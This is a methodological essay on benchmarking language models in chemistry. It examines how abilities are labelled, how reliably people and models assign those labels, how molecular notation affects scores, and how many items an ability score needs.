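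Other benchmarks classify each question in more than one way. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (2025) introduced ChemBench, which labels each of its 2,788 questions with a topic, a difficulty level and one or more skills (reasoning, calculation, knowledge and intuition). Baranwal and Vyas (2026), in *ChemPro*, sorted school-level questions by branch of chemistry and by stage of the curriculum. Average accuracy was 13 percentage points lower on entrance-exam questions than on textbook questions for the last two school years, although both cover the same syllabus. They attribute the difference to the way the exam combines steps and conditions. Scores grouped only by topic would not show this difference.

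### How the 58 abilities got their labels

Zhang and colleagues built their list and labels in three stages, with a language model doing most of the work and experts checking it:

1. The model reads each item and names the knowledge and the thinking skills that it requires, with a reason for each. All the names go into one pool.
2. The model arranges the pool into a tree. Its instructions are to keep categories on the same level similar in size and to explain how each differs from its neighbours. Experts then review and revise the whole tree.
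3. The researchers choose one level of the tree as the final list. The model labels every item from that list, again with reasons, and may not add names of its own.

The chemistry items were 1,132 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Experts checked a random 10% of the results from the first and third stages. If they found a systematic error, they corrected it throughout the dataset.

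A sample of about 113 questions will probably reveal a mistake the model makes often, but it will miss most isolated ones. It is also a weak check on rare labels. If only 11 items carry a label, there is about a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) that the sample includes none of them. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many errors the experts found.

One purpose of the expert review was to remove redundant entries, yet several of the 58 look very similar:

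| Number | Name | Definition, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Units and conversions | Convert between units in chemical contexts |
| 41 | Quantitative computation and unit management | Calculate with proper handling of units |
| 56 | Unit consistency and dimensional reasoning | Keep units consistent in calculations |
| 22 | Reaction stoichiometry and balancing | Balance equations and apply the ratios |
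| 34 | Stoichiometric and equilibrium schemas | Construct reaction schemes for complex systems |
| 42 | Stoichiometric reasoning and bookkeeping | Track the balance of materials in a process |
| 48 | Option screening and decision | Select methods and evaluate alternatives |
| 57 | Decision and option management | Evaluate and manage options |

Stoichiometry is the arithmetic of how much of each substance takes part in a reaction. Some of these pairs could be defended as a topic and a process. Ability 22 could mean knowing how to balance an equation, and 42 could mean keeping track of the quantities while solving a problem. But 41 and 56 are both processes, and it is hard to think of a calculation that needs proper handling of units but not consistent units. The same goes for 48 and 57. Every item in the set is multiple-choice, so the model may have based these two entries on the answer format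 and listed selecting an option as a chemical ability.

The table salt question from the invented benchmark could reasonably get six labels: all three for units, plus "mass-mole-amount conversions", "procedural skill" and "algorithmic and computational fluency". A model that made one error in the division would lose a point under all six labels in its profile.

Zhang and colleagues published counts per ability only for mathematics, so it is unclear how many chemistry items carry each of the 58 labels. They compared ability scores with accuracy only for abilities that had more than ten items, and they give the result as a share of all 58. Taken literally, this means that every label has at least 11 items, but the 58 may include abilities that they left out of the comparison.

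The mathematics counts are a reason for caution. Across three benchmarks with 2,599 items, the model labelled 62% of the items "synthesis and evaluation" and none "procedure execution". Procedure execution is defined as carrying out algorithms or computational steps accurately, which many mathematics questions require. Either the labelling missed one of the most common demands in the subject, or the numbers assigned to abilities in the list don't match those in the table of counts. "Procedure construction" also had no items, and only 19 of the 35 mathematical abilities had more than ten items in every benchmark.

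### What ChemInsight found

ChemInsight's main set has 203 free-form questions, worth 262 points in total and grouped into 50 bundles of related problems. Chemists wrote the questions to be difficult for chemistry students at leading universities and impossible to answer by searching a database. Each of ten models answered every question eight times, and the designers averaged the marks. Newer models have since superseded all ten.

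The "scope score" is the share of the 262 points that a model earns. A second measure, the "depth score", rewards finishing a bundle. It applies to 23 bundles whose questions build on one another. If a model earns s points in such a bundle and completes a fraction ω of it, its depth points are

2s · sin³(πω/2).

A complete answer to a 6-point bundle earns 12 depth points, while half of the bundle earns only about 2.1. The designers divide the total by 524, which is twice the points in all 50 bundles, but only 23 of them count, so even a perfect model would score below 100%.

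| Model | Scope | Depth | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.8 | 10.7 | 21.7 | 20.2 | 54.8 | 39.6 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| GPT-5 | 21.5 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 27.5 | 45.0 | 36.0 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.2 | 5.9 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 37.1 | 42.1 | 30.4 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 20.8 | 6.7 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 37.0 | 35.4 | 27.9 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 4.7 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 35.9 | 35.1 | 24.4 | 15.6 |
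| Qwen3-235B | 15.1 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 6.3 | 11.7 | 32.5 | 26.2 | 12.7 |
| Ring-1T | 15.1 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 25.7 | 31.8 | 27.5 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.4 | 2.1 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 22.5 | 29.2 | 22.5 | 13.0 |
| Ling-1T | 12.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 29.5 | 32.0 | 12.4 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 23.8 | 30.0 | 13.0 | 16.0 |

All figures are percentages. Human experts scored 36.3% on scope, so the questions were hard for people too. The designers acknowledge that depth was roughly proportional to scope for these models, but they expect depth to become more informative as scores rise.

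The six dimensions overlap heavily, although the designers say that each question belongs to a dimension by its primary objective. The maximum scores for A to F are 137, 172, 17, 78, 46 and 48.5 points, which add up to 498.5, nearly twice the 262 points in the benchmark. A and B alone add up to 309, so at least 47 points must count toward both. In the two bundles that the designers print as examples, all three questions that ask for a reaction product have the tag "AB". Unsurprisingly, given this overlap, no model's scores on A and B differ by more than 1.5 percentage points, so a reader learns hardly more from both scores than from one.

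The table gives little support to the designers' view that the models are weak in nearly every dimension except calculation and counting, which they say is the only one that doesn't depend heavily on chemical structure. Calculation was the best dimension for only three of the ten models, Gemini 3 Pro and the two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, and the DeepSeek leads were 1.6 and 0.8 points. The other seven did best at reasoning from structure to properties, which clearly depends on structure. Calculation is also scored out of just 17 points, so a single two-point question moves the score by almost 12 percentage points.

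### Chemistry or answer format?

Answers in ChemInsight are ordinary text, chemical formulas or SMILES strings. The designers report that performance on the SMILES answers accounts for about 82% of the variance in the total score, and conclude that understanding and generating SMILES is the main bottleneck for language models in chemistry.

Part of this figure is a matter of arithmetic, because the SMILES points are included in the total. Suppose that the total is T = X + Y, where X is the score on SMILES answers and Y is the score on everything else. If X and Y vary equally across models and have a correlation of r, the share of the variance in T that X accounts for is

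(1 + r) / 2.

X would still account for half of the variance with r = 0, and X and Y would each account for 82% with r = 0.64. A fairer test would compare the SMILES score with the score on the remaining questions, which share no points with it.

The designers also note that models scored similarly on text and formula answers and differed mainly on SMILES. In that case X varies more than Y, and the 82% does indicate where the models differ. But it doesn't necessarily indicate where they all do badly. If every model failed every question of some type, those questions would contribute nothing to the variance.

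The abilities are also hard to separate from the answer format. In the printed examples, all the questions tagged "AB" require a SMILES string, while the one question tagged "D, E" requires an explanation in words. If the rest of the benchmark follows this pattern, the profile partly compares answer formats.

The answers are also marked differently. A program compares each SMILES answer with the reference and accepts it only if both describe the same molecule. A language model marks the written answers and can give partial credit. For the explanation in the example, mentioning any one of five key points earns full marks. A model with a half-correct understanding of a reaction could therefore score well on D and E and get no marks on A and B.

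Results from two models by the same developer partly support this explanation. Ring-1T reasons at length before answering, and Ling-1T does not. They scored almost the same on D, but on A and B Ling-1T scored close to zero and Ring-1T scored about 5%. This fits the idea that the models differ in how well they write SMILES. But Ling-1T also scored less than half as much as Ring-1T on selectivity, so format may not explain the whole difference.

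The results of Guo and colleagues, from three years earlier, show a similar pattern. Under "reasoning", GPT models could judge whether a reaction's yield would be high (GPT-4 was right 76% to 80% of the time) and selected the correct reagents in 40% to 50% of cases. They did far worse than specialised programs at predicting products and at retrosynthesis, where they had to write SMILES. Under "understanding", the best accuracy at converting names was 8%, but on some datasets GPT models predicted properties better than older machine-learning methods. Within each capability, the models did better on tasks that involved choosing an answer than on tasks that involved generating one.

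Guo and colleagues point out that choosing is inherently easier. The wording of the prompts also helped in property prediction, where they named the property, such as blocking HIV replication. Performance fell considerably when the researchers removed the name.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ChemLLM*, turned nine such tasks, including retrosynthesis and product prediction, into 4,100 multiple-choice questions so that a model's writing style would not affect its score. (Their benchmark is also called ChemBench, but is unrelated to the one above.) Because the model no longer has to write a molecule, a retrosynthesis score here measures whether it can recognise the starting materials among the options, whereas a score under the same name from Guo and colleagues measures whether it can produce them. *CHEMSETS*, a project to test chemistry models under uniform conditions, describes scores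 as highly sensitive to prompting and answer formatting, partly because some benchmarks require special tags around the answer.

### Testing single skills and changing the notation

ChemInsight has a separate diagnosis set of 50 single-step questions that test three skills: giving a compound's IUPAC name, writing its SMILES string and predicting its properties. Experts with ordinary chemical software can answer nearly all of them.

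| Skill | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predicting properties | About 90% for reasoning models, 76% for the others |
| Common name to IUPAC name | 44.5% to 78.8% |
| Common name to SMILES | 29.4% to 56.6% |

The last two rows are the most informative, because both tasks start from a common name such as "quinine" and differ in the notation of the answer. Models did worse with SMILES, as the designers' explanation predicts. But a model may remember an IUPAC name as a phrase from its training text without being able to work out the structure, so the gap could reflect memorisation as well as skill at writing the notation. The set also tests only writing SMILES. Questions in the main set often present molecules in SMILES, so a model could also fail by misreading them.

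Property prediction shows how much a single-step test can leave out. Reasoning models answered about 90% of the single-step property questions correctly, but the best score for reasoning from structure to properties in the main set was 45%. The main questions are much harder and combine this skill with others. The diagnosis set has no questions on reaction types, calculation, selectivity or spatial imagination, so it cannot explain the scores on those dimensions.

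A more direct way to separate chemistry from notation is to keep the task the same and change only how the molecule is written. Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026), in *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, compared IUPAC names and SMILES with their own notation, MolJSON, which lists a molecule's atoms and the bonds between them. In one test, models had to construct molecules that met certain conditions, such as having a fluorine and a chlorine atom a given number of bonds apart. Each notation was tested on the same 494 sets of conditions. GPT-5 succeeded 95.3% of the time when it answered in MolJSON, 76.3% with IUPAC names and 64.0% with SMILES. For molecules with fused rings, which share a bond, the figures were 92%, 56% and 42%.

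A benchmark that accepted only SMILES would have understated GPT-5's ability to construct molecules. GPT-5 scored 64% with SMILES, and switching to MolJSON eliminated about seven-eighths of its errors. MolJSON was new, so familiarity from training can't explain its advantage.

Runcie and colleagues also tested reading and writing separately. When GPT-5 translated SMILES into MolJSON, it got 92.3% of the molecules exactly right, so it could usually read SMILES. When it translated MolJSON into SMILES, it got 48.3% right. ChemInsight's designers blamed both the comprehension and the generation of SMILES, but for GPT-5, one of the models they tested, these results point mainly to generation. GPT-5 also made some reading errors. When asked to count the bonds between two atoms, it was right 98.5% of the time with MolJSON, 92.2% with SMILES and 82.7% with IUPAC names.

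Runcie and colleagues chose these tasks because they require almost no knowledge of reactions. In ChemInsight, a model has to work out what a reaction produces before it can write the product down, so a better notation would probably recover a smaller share of the lost points. Finding out how much smaller would require running ChemInsight in a second notation.

It would be convenient if SMILES lowered every score by a similar amount, but the effect depends on the task. Raja, Morris and Chai (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, gave 16 models eight tasks in nine notations, and no notation was best throughout:

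- For counting atoms, the notation InChI was best or tied for best with 12 of the 16 models. An InChI string includes the molecular formula, so a model can read off the count.
- For matching a molecule to a description, IUPAC names were best or tied with all 16. These names contain parts of words that also appear in descriptions.
- For recognising molecules that differ only in electric charge, two forms of SMILES did best. SMILES shows a charge as a visible character, while many models were no better than chance with IUPAC names.
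- For telling apart molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements, notations that list every atom and bond did best.

In the first three cases the notation contains part of the answer. A profile based on InChI would make a model look better at counting atoms, and one based on SMILES would make it look better at recognising charges, even though the model's knowledge of chemistry was the same. *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* (2026) describes the underlying problem as one of access, meaning that a model may be able to use what it knows about a molecule when given one name for it but not another.

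Scores also depend on how long a model reasons. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* divides chemistry differently, into interpreting structures, translating them into chemical concepts and reasoning with theory, and gives all its molecules in SMILES. Earlier models had scored close to zero at turning SMILES into IUPAC names. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly named about 33% of a set of simple ring molecules at its lowest reasoning setting, and about 80% at the two higher settings. A score for translating structures therefore applies only to a model at a particular setting, and a weakness in one generation of models may be largely gone in the next.

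Notation can also change which model looks best. Raja and colleagues found that models with special training in chemistry did well with SMILES but much worse with notations that list atoms and bonds. A benchmark that uses only SMILES would make these models appear to have a general understanding of structure that they lack. Designers can check for this by asking some questions in two notations and reporting the scores separately, much as Baranwal and Vyas do for multiple-choice and numerical questions.

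## How reliably do people and models assign the labels?

An ability score is computed from the items labelled with that ability, so it can change when someone else assigns the labels. Researchers test labels by having a second labeller repeat the work or by asking judges to accept or reject existing labels. Both tests usually produce a percentage, which can easily be high when a label is rare.

### Agreement and chance

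Suppose two chemists read 100 items and mark the ones that require knowledge of radioactive decay. Each marks five, but they have only one in common.

| | Second chemist: yes | Second chemist: no |
|---|---|---|
| First chemist: yes | 1 | 4 |
| First chemist: no | 4 | 91 |

The chemists agree on 92 items, but for 91 of those they agree only that the label doesn't apply. Two people who each marked 5% of the items at random would agree about 90.5% of the time, since 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

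κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. If each chemist had marked half of the items, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84. In a taxonomy with dozens of entries most labels are rare, so raw agreement will look good almost regardless of how well the labellers did.

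In *Difficulties implementing a mental health guideline*, two psychologists sorted interview statements into categories and agreed 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.72. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. On one topic they agreed 90% of the time, but kappa was only 0.44 because they used just two categories, which put chance agreement at about 82%. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply a similar correction to larger groups of labellers.

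### Relevant labels and missing labels

Labellers can agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and still omit a label that an item needs. If two chemists both label the table salt question as calculation alone, their label is relevant, but the item still lacks one for knowing the formula. It therefore helps to check separately whether each assigned label is relevant, whether a needed label is missing, and whether another labeller would choose the same set. Most published checks on language model benchmarks cover only relevance.

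| Labels from | Judges | What they decided | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moayeri and colleagues | Three models | Is the skill relevant to the item? | 94.1% |
| Moayeri and colleagues | People, 640 labels | Is the skill relevant to the item? | 95.7% |
| Ye and colleagues | Ten students, 200 instructions | Is the skill relevant to the instruction? | 95.2% |
| Arda and colleagues | Three engineers, 780 labels | Does answering require the skill? | 83.6% |

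A judge who accepted every label would score 100% on such a test, so Moayeri and colleagues mixed each item's real labels with an equal number drawn at random from the whole collection. The judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an earlier GPT-4 model, rarely accepted the random labels.

However, the random labels were easy to reject because the researchers excluded any that closely resembled a real label. This prevented a paraphrase from counting as an error, but it also removed the hardest cases. A model can reject "treble clef recognition" for a question about molar mass without being able to distinguish a problem that needs stoichiometry from one that needs only unit conversion. The labelling prompt also asked for broad names, and a name like "reading comprehension" is relevant to nearly every question. The 94.1% is therefore good evidence that few labels are absurd, but weak evidence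 that the labels distinguish between similar abilities.

People and the judging models agreed on 92.8% of decisions, but the agreement expected by chance depends on which labels that figure covers. If it covers only the real labels, which both sides nearly always accepted, chance agreement is about 90% and kappa is about 0.26. If half of the labels were random ones, chance agreement is close to 50% and kappa is about 0.86.

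The judges accepted about the same share of GPT-4o's labels whether or not it had answered the item correctly. In one printed example, GPT-4o misidentified the notes on a sheet of music but correctly listed reading the clef and locating the notes as skills. This matters because benchmarks need items that strong models get wrong. Moayeri and colleagues warn that the result may not hold on harder benchmarks and recommend repeating the check on any new set.

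Arda and colleagues report a lower rate, 83.6%, but their test was stricter. Their judges, who each had a master's degree in engineering, decided whether an item required the skill, not just whether the skill was relevant. Labels with similar names had also already been merged, which adds errors. One merged group, "Quadratic Formula", has 451 items. A printed example asks where the function √(√(x² − 16) − 3) is defined. This only requires x² to be at least 25, so the quadratic formula isn't needed. The judges saw revised, more descriptive names, and the 83.6% applies to those.

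The judges mostly agreed about which labels to reject (kappa = 0.715). The acceptance rate fell to 81.7% when every skill counted equally. The researchers sampled up to ten items per skill and took every item from skills with fewer than ten, so the drop means that labels for the smallest skills were wrong more often.

In the check by Ye and colleagues, the students saw the skills that GPT-4 had picked and could mark any of them as not applicable. They also rated the difficulty of each instruction from 1 to 5, but without seeing a suggested rating, and their agreement with one another was moderate (alpha = 0.540). Difficulty may be harder to judge than relevance. But accepting a plausible suggestion is also easier than arriving at it independently, so acceptance rates probably overstate how often people would have chosen the same labels themselves.

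None of these judges could add a label. Arda and colleagues say they did not test for missing skills, and Moayeri and colleagues offer no direct evidence that their lists are complete. Ye and colleagues allow at most three skills per instruction, so some omissions are inevitable.

A study of medical exams suggests that even careful coders can often miss things. In *Associations between item characteristics and statistical performance*, three people coded 173 paediatrics questions and looked for flaws in how they were written. One, a trainee, found 93% of the flaws. If the other two had only checked each other's lists, they would have agreed closely and missed nearly all of the flaws. Finding missing labels requires several people to label the same items from scratch and compare their lists.

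### Would another labeller choose the same set?

Moayeri and colleagues had three other models label items with the same prompt as GPT-4o, then calculated the share of labels that had a match in the other model's list. This overlap was somewhat lower than the agreement between models that only judged existing labels, which was above 0.9. The researchers suspect the gap comes from incomplete lists. The overlap measure doesn't correct for chance, and two lists of about ten labels each, some of them very broad, will often have matches by accident.

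The overlap of 0.37 that Arda and colleagues found when they showed the labelling model a reference solution instead understates agreement, because it compares words and not meanings. "Calculating moles from mass" and "converting grams to moles" describe the same skill but share one word out of seven, an overlap of 0.14. It is fairer to compare the 0.37 with the overlap of 0.73 between two runs that saw only the question, since differences in wording lower that figure too.

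Arda and colleagues asked another model, GPT-4.1-mini, whether the labels made with the solution or those made without it were better for each of 600 items, without telling it which set was which. They presented each pair in both orders and kept only the 357 items for which the model picked the same set both times. It picked the labels made with the solution for 49.6% of these items and those made without it for 50.4%.

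The overall result was nearly a tie, but the model's preference differed by subject. For competition mathematics, it preferred the labels made from the question alone 59% of the time. For graduate-level science, it preferred the labels made with the solution 61% of the time. One possible reason is that a science question may not show which facts and methods it requires, whereas a worked mathematics solution limits the labeller to one of several possible methods. The model had no consistent preference on the other 243 items, either because the two sets of labels were about equally good or because it couldn't tell which was better.

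### How well people agree on exam questions

Teachers and examiners have sorted questions by the thinking they require for much longer, and their results are a useful comparison. In *Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam*, two of the researchers independently assigned 164 statistics questions to the first three levels of Bloom's taxonomy, using a list of typical verbs and tasks for each level. Their kappa was 0.67. Given how common each level was, this means they disagreed on about 20% of the questions, even though they had designed the study together and had only three levels to choose from.

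The three coders of the paediatrics exams all agreed on 85% of their codes, but on only 67% of those that required a subjective judgement. In 40% of all their disagreements, they differed by one level in Bloom's taxonomy or in clinical relevance. So much of the disagreement is about where one level ends and the next begins, which matters less for a rating on a scale than for a label that is either present or absent.

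Agreement can also be much lower. In *Performance of the Ebel standard-setting method*, 49 raters judged the difficulty and relevance of questions from a Canadian certification exam in internal medicine to help set the pass mark. Fleiss' kappa was 0.10 for difficulty and 0.11 for relevance, and giving raters the correct answers hardly improved agreement. The ratings also correlated weakly with how many candidates answered each question correctly (0.22 when the raters had the answers and 0.05 when they didn't). Most candidates got most questions right, which left little variation to predict, but that doesn't explain why the raters disagreed with one another.

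Two groups of judges can differ greatly in how consistently they apply the same scheme. In *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests*, two groups rated the same exams. On the multiple-choice exam, kappa for relevance was 0.805 in one group and 0.389 in the other. Kappa for difficulty was low in both, at 0.256 and 0.191. A published kappa therefore describes how well particular people agreed when using a scheme, and new labellers may agree much more or much less.

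### Graded ratings

To check GPT-4o's ratings of how much each item demands, Zhou and colleagues drew 50 items for each of the 18 scales, with at least three from every level. Five of the researchers divided up the 900 rating tasks so that three of them completed each one independently. They then discussed any item on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled smaller differences by majority vote.

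They measured agreement with an index called r_WG, which compares the variance of the ratings for an item with the variance expected if raters picked levels at random:

r_WG = 1 − s² / σ².

With six equally likely levels, the variance σ² is 35/12, about 2.92. Average agreement was 0.83 among the three people before their meeting and 0.86 between GPT-4o and the agreed ratings. Researchers generally consider agreement above 0.7 good.

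These r_WG values are compatible with frequent errors. If GPT-4o had been one level off on every item, s² would have been 0.5 and r_WG would have been 0.83. It would have scored the actual 0.86 by being one level off on about four items in five, or two levels off on about one in five. Even a one-level error matters because it can move an item into or out of a slice. Unlike kappa, r_WG also gives full credit for agreeing on a level that nearly every item has. The ratings did predict which items models got right, so they can't be mostly noise, but the agreement figures alone don't rule out many items being in the wrong slice.

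The difference between 0.86 and 0.83 also doesn't mean that GPT-4o rates better than people do. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, explains that averaging several people's ratings removes some of their individual quirks, so a model can agree with the average more closely than the people agree with each other. In that study, two experts had a kappa of 0.40 on the quality they found hardest to judge, while models agreed with the experts' average at 0.63 or better on all three qualities. Reaching a consensus through discussion has a similar effect.

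Some raters attributed their disagreements to misreading terms in a second language or lacking the knowledge to judge the hardest items. Raters also couldn't explain some of their ratings afterwards and blamed tiredness. Rating 50 items on one scale took 30 to 60 minutes. Agreement among people was highest, at about 0.91, for knowledge of natural science and three other scales. It was lowest, at 0.70, for knowledge of social science, where the raters' cultural backgrounds may have contributed to the disagreement.

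### When one model labels, checks and judges

Using a second model to check labels works only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Suppose 10 of 100 labels are wrong and the checking model accepts all the correct ones. If it catches nine of the ten errors, it accepts 91 labels. If it instead makes the same mistake as the labeller on five of the ten and catches about 4.5 of the other five, it accepts about 95.5 labels, a higher rate even though it misses more errors.

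A model's agreement with itself is even less informative. Ye and colleagues measured self-agreement for the grades that models give to answers, not for labels. Three runs of GPT-4 agreed with an alpha of 0.835, compared with 0.488 among three people. But alpha fell to 0.471 when the three graders were GPT-3.5, Claude and GPT-4, so most of the apparent advantage over people came from using the same grader three times.

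The benchmark of Zhou and colleagues relies on GPT-4o at several stages:

- It rates the demands of every item.
- It flagged items with a doubtful reference answer, subjective wording or ambiguity, and the researchers removed the worst, 16% of the original 21,996.
- It marks the tested models' answers, together with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- It is one of the 15 tested models.

If GPT-4o misunderstands an item, it may both misjudge the item's demands and answer it wrongly. It may also flag the correct reference answer as an error, which would remove an item that it had failed. A researcher checked 50 items whose reference answers GPT-4o had rated lowest, and agreed with GPT-4o in 32% of cases, disagreed in 6% and was uncertain in 62%. The marking is better supported, since the researchers checked 100 marks by hand and found 98 correct.

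If the ratings shared GPT-4o's errors, they could predict its successes unusually well, but any such effect is probably small. GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, with a score of 0.88 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. Llama-3.1-405B, which comes from a different developer, was almost as predictable, with a score of 0.87.

Checking with a model from another developer is a partial remedy. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to break expert-written reference answers into checklists and to judge whether models' answers matched them. On four tasks, the judging was repeated with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the two models' judgements agreed with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.89. The judgements are therefore unlikely to reflect a peculiarity of GPT-4o, but both models could share errors that come from similar training text. Only checks by people, or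 against some fact about the items that no model supplied, can detect such errors.

### More than one route to the answer

Even labels that everyone accepts may not describe how a particular model answers a question. In the table salt question, one model might add the atomic masses of sodium and chlorine and then divide. Another might remember the molar mass of salt and need only the division. A third might write code to do the arithmetic, and a fourth might have seen the question in training and recall the answer. The Q-matrix has one row per item, so the labels are the same for all four models. A fully accurate table would need an entry qᵢⱼₖ for each model i, instead of one entry qⱼₖ for all models.

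Arda and colleagues give two examples of how much a row of skill labels can leave out. Each example is an item with two labels. They used a statistical model to estimate which language models had mastered each skill, then compared how often each group solved the item.

| Item and its two skills | Both skills | First only | Second only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book-trading puzzle: tracking events, tracking trades | 74% | 33% | 22% | 10% |
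| Writing task: meeting a word count, adapting dialogue in Urdu | 93% | 97% | 42% | 12% |

In the Q-matrix, both items have a 1 for each of their two skills. The puzzle does seem to require both, but on the writing task, models that had mastered only the word-count skill did as well as models that had mastered both. Arda and colleagues say that either skill is enough for the writing task. The 42% suggests that the Urdu skill alone often isn't sufficient for it. These are only two items, and the groups may differ in overall strength, but a failure on the writing task is poor evidence of a weakness in Urdu.

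One alternative is to label each model's own written solutions. These labels would fit the model better, though a written solution may not reflect how the model actually reached its answer. The larger problem is that models could not be compared fairly, because each model's skill scores would be based on a different set of items. A model that avoided calculation wherever it could, for example, would have its calculation score based on different items from other models' scores. Using the same labels for every model keeps the comparison fair, but the calculation score then measures performance on items that people usually solve by calculating, which is not quite the same as the ability to calculate.

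### How wrong labels change the scores

Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of calculation items and 50% of structure items, a true gap of 30 points. Each label covers 60 items, but ten of them belong under the other label. That error rate, one in six, is about the share of labels that judges rejected in the study by Arda and colleagues.

| Slice | Correctly labelled items | Mislabelled items | Measured accuracy |
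|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 40 of 50 right | 5 of 10 right | 45 of 60, or 75% |
| Structure | 25 of 50 right | 8 of 10 right | 33 of 60, or 55% |

The labeling errors reduce the measured gap to 20 points, a third less than the true gap of 30. In general, if a share e of the items in each slice belongs in the other, the measured gap is (1 − 2e) times the true one. With an error rate of 5.9%, as in the check by Moayeri and colleagues, the measured gap would be about 26 points. Adding more items with the same error rate would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

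Mixing the slices for two abilities also makes the abilities look more closely related than they are. Each score then depends partly on the other ability, so the two scores tend to rise and fall together across models even if the abilities are unrelated.

Wrong labels can also widen a gap. The ten misplaced items in the structure slice could instead be very hard items of some third kind. If the model got only one of them right, the structure score would fall to 26 of 60, or 43%. If the calculation slice had no mislabeled items, the gap would grow to 37 points.

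Moayeri and colleagues argue that missing labels do less harm than wrong ones, because leaving out items at random makes a slice smaller without changing its expected accuracy. This is correct for random omissions, but a labeller is more likely to overlook a skill when it plays a small part in the solution. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on 50 calculation items with easy arithmetic and 50% of the time on 50 with hard arithmetic, so its expected accuracy on all 100 is 70%. If the labeller misses 40 items at random, the expected accuracy is still 70%. If all 40 are easy ones, the slice has 10 easy and 50 hard items left, and expected accuracy drops to 57% even though the model is no worse at calculation.

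## How many items does an ability score need?

Even if every label is correct, an ability score depends on which items are in the slice. A model that can answer 70% of questions of some kind may get five right in one set of ten and nine in another. Measuring its accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 items, and most slices are much smaller. Comparing models takes more items, especially when researchers search hundreds of slices for the widest gap.

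### The error in one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its designers could have asked. The aim is to estimate p, the model's accuracy on the whole pool. The mark on one item is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variances of n independent marks add up to np(1 − p). Accuracy is the sum of the marks divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error, is the square root of the result:

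SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score contains the true accuracy about 95% of the time. For a model with 70% accuracy, in percentage points:

| Items | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 | ± 28 |
| 30 | 8.4 | ± 16 |
| 100 | 4.6 | ± 9 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | ± 3 |

Halving the error takes four times as many items.

The formula is unreliable for very small slices. If a model gets 10 out of 10 items right, the estimated standard error is zero, even though 10 items can't establish that its accuracy is exactly 100%. An interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson devised in 1927 handles such cases better. For 10 out of 10, it runs from 72% to 100%.

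The formula also assumes the items are independent. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error was about three times as large, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. The same problem affects any slice that draws several items from one passage or from one of ChemInsight's bundles of related problems.

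### Comparing two models

If two models answer different items, the variances of their scores add, and the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 times that of one score. If they answer the same items, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and the difference changes less. With equal accuracy and a correlation of r between the two models' marks, the standard error of the difference is

√(2p(1 − p)(1 − r)/n).

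Suppose two models answer the same 100 items. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 20. The first model alone is right on 15 and the second alone on 5, so the scores are 75% and 65%. Treating the scores as coming from different items gives the 10-point gap a standard error of 6.4 points, so the gap could easily be chance. Calculating the standard error from the item-by-item differences gives 4.4 points, which is less than half the gap.

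Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired difference between two models' scores has about the same standard error as one model's score. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' scores on the same items.

| Items | SE of difference, different items | SE of difference, same items |
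|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.5 | 14.5 |
| 30 | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Wang measured whole benchmarks. Items that share an ability label may be more alike in difficulty, which would lower the correlation and make pairing less helpful.

A benchmark designer can also work backwards from the gap that matters. To detect a true difference of δ in 80% of cases, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a benchmark needs

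n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

items, where V is the variance of the difference on a single item. Miller's example gives 969 items for a gap of 3 points, using V = 1/9. The correlation of 0.5 in that example actually makes V equal to 1/12, which reduces the number to 727. But the example also assumes that a model never varies its answer to the same question. With Wang's rule, which includes that variation, V is 0.21 at 70% accuracy. A gap of 3 points then takes about 1,830 items and a gap of 10 points about 165.

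### Narrower abilities have fewer items

If N items carry L labels each, spread evenly over K abilities, each ability has NL/K items. The chemistry set that Zhang and colleagues used has 1,132 items and 58 abilities. With three labels per item and an even spread, each ability would have about 59 items, and its score would have an interval of about ±12 points. Reducing that to ±5 points would take more than 6,000 items in the whole set.

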